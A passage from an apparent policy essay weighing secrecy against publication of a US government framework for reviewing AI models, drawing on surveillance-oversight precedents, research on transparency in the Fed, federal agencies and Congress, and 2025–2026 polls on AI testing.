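| AI framework | The terms, the designations and the partners | No confirmed outside body | Anonymous briefings and press reports | Text still secret after 4 months |

The telephone records programme shows the risk of relying only on oversight conducted in secret. A court renewed the programme every 90 days and committees received briefings, yet it ran for years on a legal interpretation that an appeals court later rejected. Nobody has shown that any court or committee has read the AI framework, and this weaker supervision is unlikely to work better.

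But the telephone programme collected information about millions of people who could not have known that it affected them. An AI developer knows when officials have its model, has lawyers, and can complain to Congress or the press unless it has agreed not to. That should make a serious abuse of a developer easier to discover. Privacy is also less of a concern, because a test of an unreleased model needn't involve any customer's data, whereas the Apple notice could expose people's photographs and messages to the authorities. The public's interest in model reviews lies more in whether the tests are sound, whether officials treat companies fairly and what the NSA does with the models.

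However, a company's knowledge of an order is not always a good safeguard. The telephone companies knew about the bulk orders, but in August 2013 the surveillance court noted that none of them had ever challenged one. Apple fought the British notice, perhaps partly because it threatened a feature Apple sold, whereas the telephone companies were handing over records about other people. Developers have as much at stake as Apple, since the models are their main product, but they also need the government's goodwill for their next release. Organisations that officials do not choose as trusted partners have no part in the review.

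CFIUS is the closest of the three to model review. It examines a business decision by a company that knows about the review, needs a prompt answer and has commercial secrets to protect. But CFIUS has no secret tests that a buyer could prepare for if they were disclosed. It also receives hundreds of filings a year, so it can more easily publish totals without identifying anyone, while a review of perhaps a dozen models a year would have to leave out more. These differences affect how much officials could publish about the tests and results, but they don't justify keeping the timetable, or the conditions under which officials may use a model, from its developer.

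## What research finds about secrecy, debate and trust

Earlier secret access schemes show what can go wrong when officials hide a rule, but a few cases can't establish how often this happens. Social scientists and government auditors have tested some of the assumptions both sides make, such as whether people speak more freely in private and whether openness increases trust. The older studies cover central bankers, regulators, legislators and schools, not AI, so applying them to the voluntary framework takes some guesswork.

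### Whether publicity spoils a discussion

If the candour argument for secrecy is right, people hold back when they expect the public to read their words. The US Federal Reserve tested this by accident. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

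Alan Greenspan, the committee's chair, warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) tests this by using software to compare what 19 members said in the four years before and the four years after the discovery. At each meeting, members first gave their views of the economy, which they had prepared over several weeks. They then debated interest rates, mostly reacting to a proposal from Greenspan. The table shows how the interest rate debate changed.

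| Per member, per meeting | Average change | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +92 (30%) | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −1.0 (16%) | −1.6 |
| Questions | −0.4 (29%) | −0.5 |
| Numbers cited | +1.9 (45%) | +1.6 |

The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed. This comparison is better evidence than the averages, which could have other causes. After 1993, staff lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions. Editing should have affected everyone at a meeting about equally, but newcomers had more reason to care who would read their words because they had more of a reputation to build. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a false date, October 1990, they found almost no significant differences.

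Newcomers seem to have prepared more once they knew about the transcripts. In the discussion of the economy, compared with veterans, they cited about four more numbers per meeting than before and raised a wider range of topics. But in the interest rate debate they kept to fewer topics, and the software's estimate of their chance of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by about three percentage points relative to veterans. Greenspan was therefore partly right. Newcomers changed their behavior even though outsiders would not read the transcripts for five years.

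Hansen and colleagues think the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity, because the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues later discussed. Some of that evidence is open to doubt, since a member who sticks to the committee's usual topics will also seem to predict them. But the effect also appeared within meetings, when newcomers raised a wider range of topics in the first discussion. The researchers don't claim that American monetary policy improved.

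The study's findings are a good reason for the White House to keep some conversations about the framework private. A junior official might hesitate to challenge the NSA's view of a model if the exchange would eventually become public. But the study also suggests that people may prepare less when they expect no outside readers. The Bank of England gets some of the benefits of both privacy and publication. Members of its interest rate committee debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on the next, and in 2015 the bank decided to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Officials could similarly keep meetings about the framework confidential and publish companies' written comments on it after a delay.

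These findings are not evidence for withholding the framework itself. Hansen and colleagues studied what happens when a committee publishes its deliberations, not its final rules. Officials could release all seven pages of the framework without revealing who argued for what.

### What agencies do with late comments

Agencies often make binding rules without proposing them to the public first. In 2012, GAO reported on a random sample of 1,338 rules that federal agencies had published between 2003 and 2010. It estimated that agencies had skipped the proposal for about 35% of the 568 major rules published in that period, or about 200 rules, and for 44% of other rules. Major rules typically affect the economy by $100 million a year or more.

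The auditors examined 123 of these major rules. Agencies had invited comments on 77 of them after publication, but for 26 of those they neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26, which defined a "pre-existing condition" under the 2010 health care law, drew 4,627 comments, and the agency had published no response to them when the auditors reported.

According to GAO, when agencies did respond, they often improved the rules. That may partly reflect which agencies chose to respond, since those that had received useful comments had more reason to reopen their rules. In a later survey, in 2020, almost all of 52 government offices also told GAO that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. But the offices were describing their own work, and a substantive change isn't always an improvement.

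The White House can cite these figures to show that agencies often skip public comment even for rules that bind people, which the framework does not, at least formally. Critics can answer that outsiders often notice something officials have missed. But the agencies in the 2012 study published their finished rules, so the study does not support keeping a final text secret.

As a practical compromise, officials could publish the framework now and take comments while it stays in use. The 26 rules on which agencies did not answer comments are a reason to also set a deadline for replying. GAO asked the White House budget office to issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond to late comments, but the office did not think guidance would help much.

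### What ordinary legislators get to read

In *Information Control*, a study of the House of Representatives, Curry (2011) found that party leaders and committee chairs often make it difficult for members to know what they are voting on. People who want Congress to write the rules for government access to AI systems often assume that members will know this. James Curry, a political scientist, interviewed 30 members and staff and analysed 275 important bills from 2001 to 2008. He later developed the argument in a book, *Legislating in the Dark*.

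Curry measured how long each bill was available between leaving its last committee and reaching the House floor. Bills on the Speaker's priorities were available for 127 hours on average, compared with 228 hours for other bills. When one party held both Congress and the presidency, the gap was wider for the president's priorities, which were available for 39 hours, compared with 260 for other bills. The shortest interval he describes was for a 100-page bill on energy taxes in 2008, which reached the floor two minutes after it became available.

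Leaders were also more likely to rewrite their priority bills at the last moment, using "self-executing" provisions, which change a bill automatically when the House adopts the rules for debating it. About 35% of bills on the Speaker's priorities had such a provision, compared with 20% of others. Members who lacked the time to read a bill relied on selective summaries from their leaders. "We often cherry pick the information," one leadership staffer told Curry.

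These comparisons don't prove that leaders hurried bills to hide something, since a priority bill may be urgent, or members may already know its contents from months of debate. The book also links short notice, late changes and complicated text to more partisan votes, according to Lee Drutman's review in Washington Monthly. But leaders may save those methods for bills that already divide the parties. Drutman complained that the book largely ignores lobbyists, who supply much of the information that members can't get from their leaders.

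Curry also found that leaders tended to restrict information most when interest groups were heavily involved in a bill and the public was paying little attention. A clause on how long the NSA may keep an unreleased AI model would probably meet both conditions. This weakens the argument that only a legislature should set the rules on access, unless the legislature also gives its members time to read them.

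The study also gives some support to the view that a briefing is a poor substitute for a document. House leaders could choose what members heard because they controlled the text, and officials have the same advantage when they describe the framework to a company or a senator. Publishing the framework would reduce that advantage but not remove it. Curry warned, in a passage quoted in LegBranch's *Is the House of Representatives Legislating In the Dark?*, that reading a bill is "far from enough" for members who lack the technical knowledge to understand its effects. A member who read that a model must pass a certain benchmark would still need someone independent to explain whether the benchmark was any good.

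### Whether openness earns acceptance

Experiments by Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist in Sweden, and her colleagues suggest that transparency's effect on trust depends on what people get to see. A 2011 study by de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept how officials had made a decision if they learned the reasoning behind it. Officials could get this benefit by deciding in private and then explaining themselves carefully. Letting people see the entire debate worked better only if the debate was respectful and rational.

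*When does transparency generate legitimacy* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) described experiments in which participants read about invented decisions in schools. Openness could make people more accepting of decisions, but the researchers called the idea of a simple positive link naive. The subject of the decision may also matter. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) argued that openness does less to increase acceptance when a decision involves trade-offs about people's lives or well-being. That experiment had more than 1,000 participants, according to The Living Library.

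Based on these findings, the White House could probably gain some acceptance just by publishing the framework with a careful explanation, even if it kept every meeting confidential. The experiments give less support for opening the discussions themselves, since a leaked quarrel between the Treasury and the national cyber director might well make people trust the result less. However, the experiments used an invented decision about a school, which is very different from a secret review by an intelligence agency. Openness may also earn less acceptance than it did in those experiments if a review has to weigh giving hospitals early access to a model against the risk that attackers might steal it.

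A rule can increase trust without increasing accountability in Bovens's sense, and vice versa. People may trust officials who answer to nobody, and participants in an experiment might accept a persuasive but misleading explanation as readily as an honest one. Americans who had never heard of the telephone records programme had no particular reason to distrust it. Publishing the AI framework could reveal a serious flaw, which would reduce trust in the officials who wrote it but make it easier to hold them to account.

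### What Americans want from AI testing

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 deal with AI directly. The AI Policy Institute, a policy group that polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, about a week after Trump signed the June order. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the question wording, and its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares the answers.

| Question | For more oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
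|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Required review before release, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Required safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Most respondents wanted a stronger system than the voluntary framework, which supports passing a statute more than it supports either secrecy or publication. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because support varied by 19 points depending on the question, and the respondents came from opt-in online panels. One question also said officials were still "considering" an executive order on model reviews, although Trump had already signed one.

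Public support for testing seems to predate this year's news. In a University of Maryland survey, 79% favoured requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. However, the question was about programs that make decisions, not frontier models that can hack.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, more people wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release (72%) than wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The June 2026 order gives the main role to the NSA and doesn't require any outside check on its tests.

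Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, in which 89% wanted companies to be required to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Respondents went further than the September coalition, which accepted that the government might withhold some material for security reasons. But the question did not mention that published results could help an attacker, and support would probably have been lower if it had. The question also covered companies' test results rather than the rules for government reviews, so the survey is only indirect evidence that people want the framework published.

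Many Americans want the government to act on AI but have little confidence in how it is acting now. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll released in October in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Confidence may depend partly on which party is in power. In February, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. If confidence does depend on who is in power, a change of president could lead one party to trust the same secret framework more and the other to trust it less, even if the quality of supervision stayed the same.

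Many people are also suspicious of companies' part in writing the rules. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 33% were unsure. The survey doesn't measure how much influence companies have.

To measure companies' influence, a researcher must compare what the companies asked for with what changed between drafts. Anyone can try this with the European code of practice, because its drafts are public. For the June 2026 order, the comparison is possible only because someone leaked the May version. Some companies had wanted 14 days instead of 90, and the signed order allowed 30. That looks like influence, although officials may have had their own reasons for the change. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the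 framework because they have neither the drafts nor the final text.
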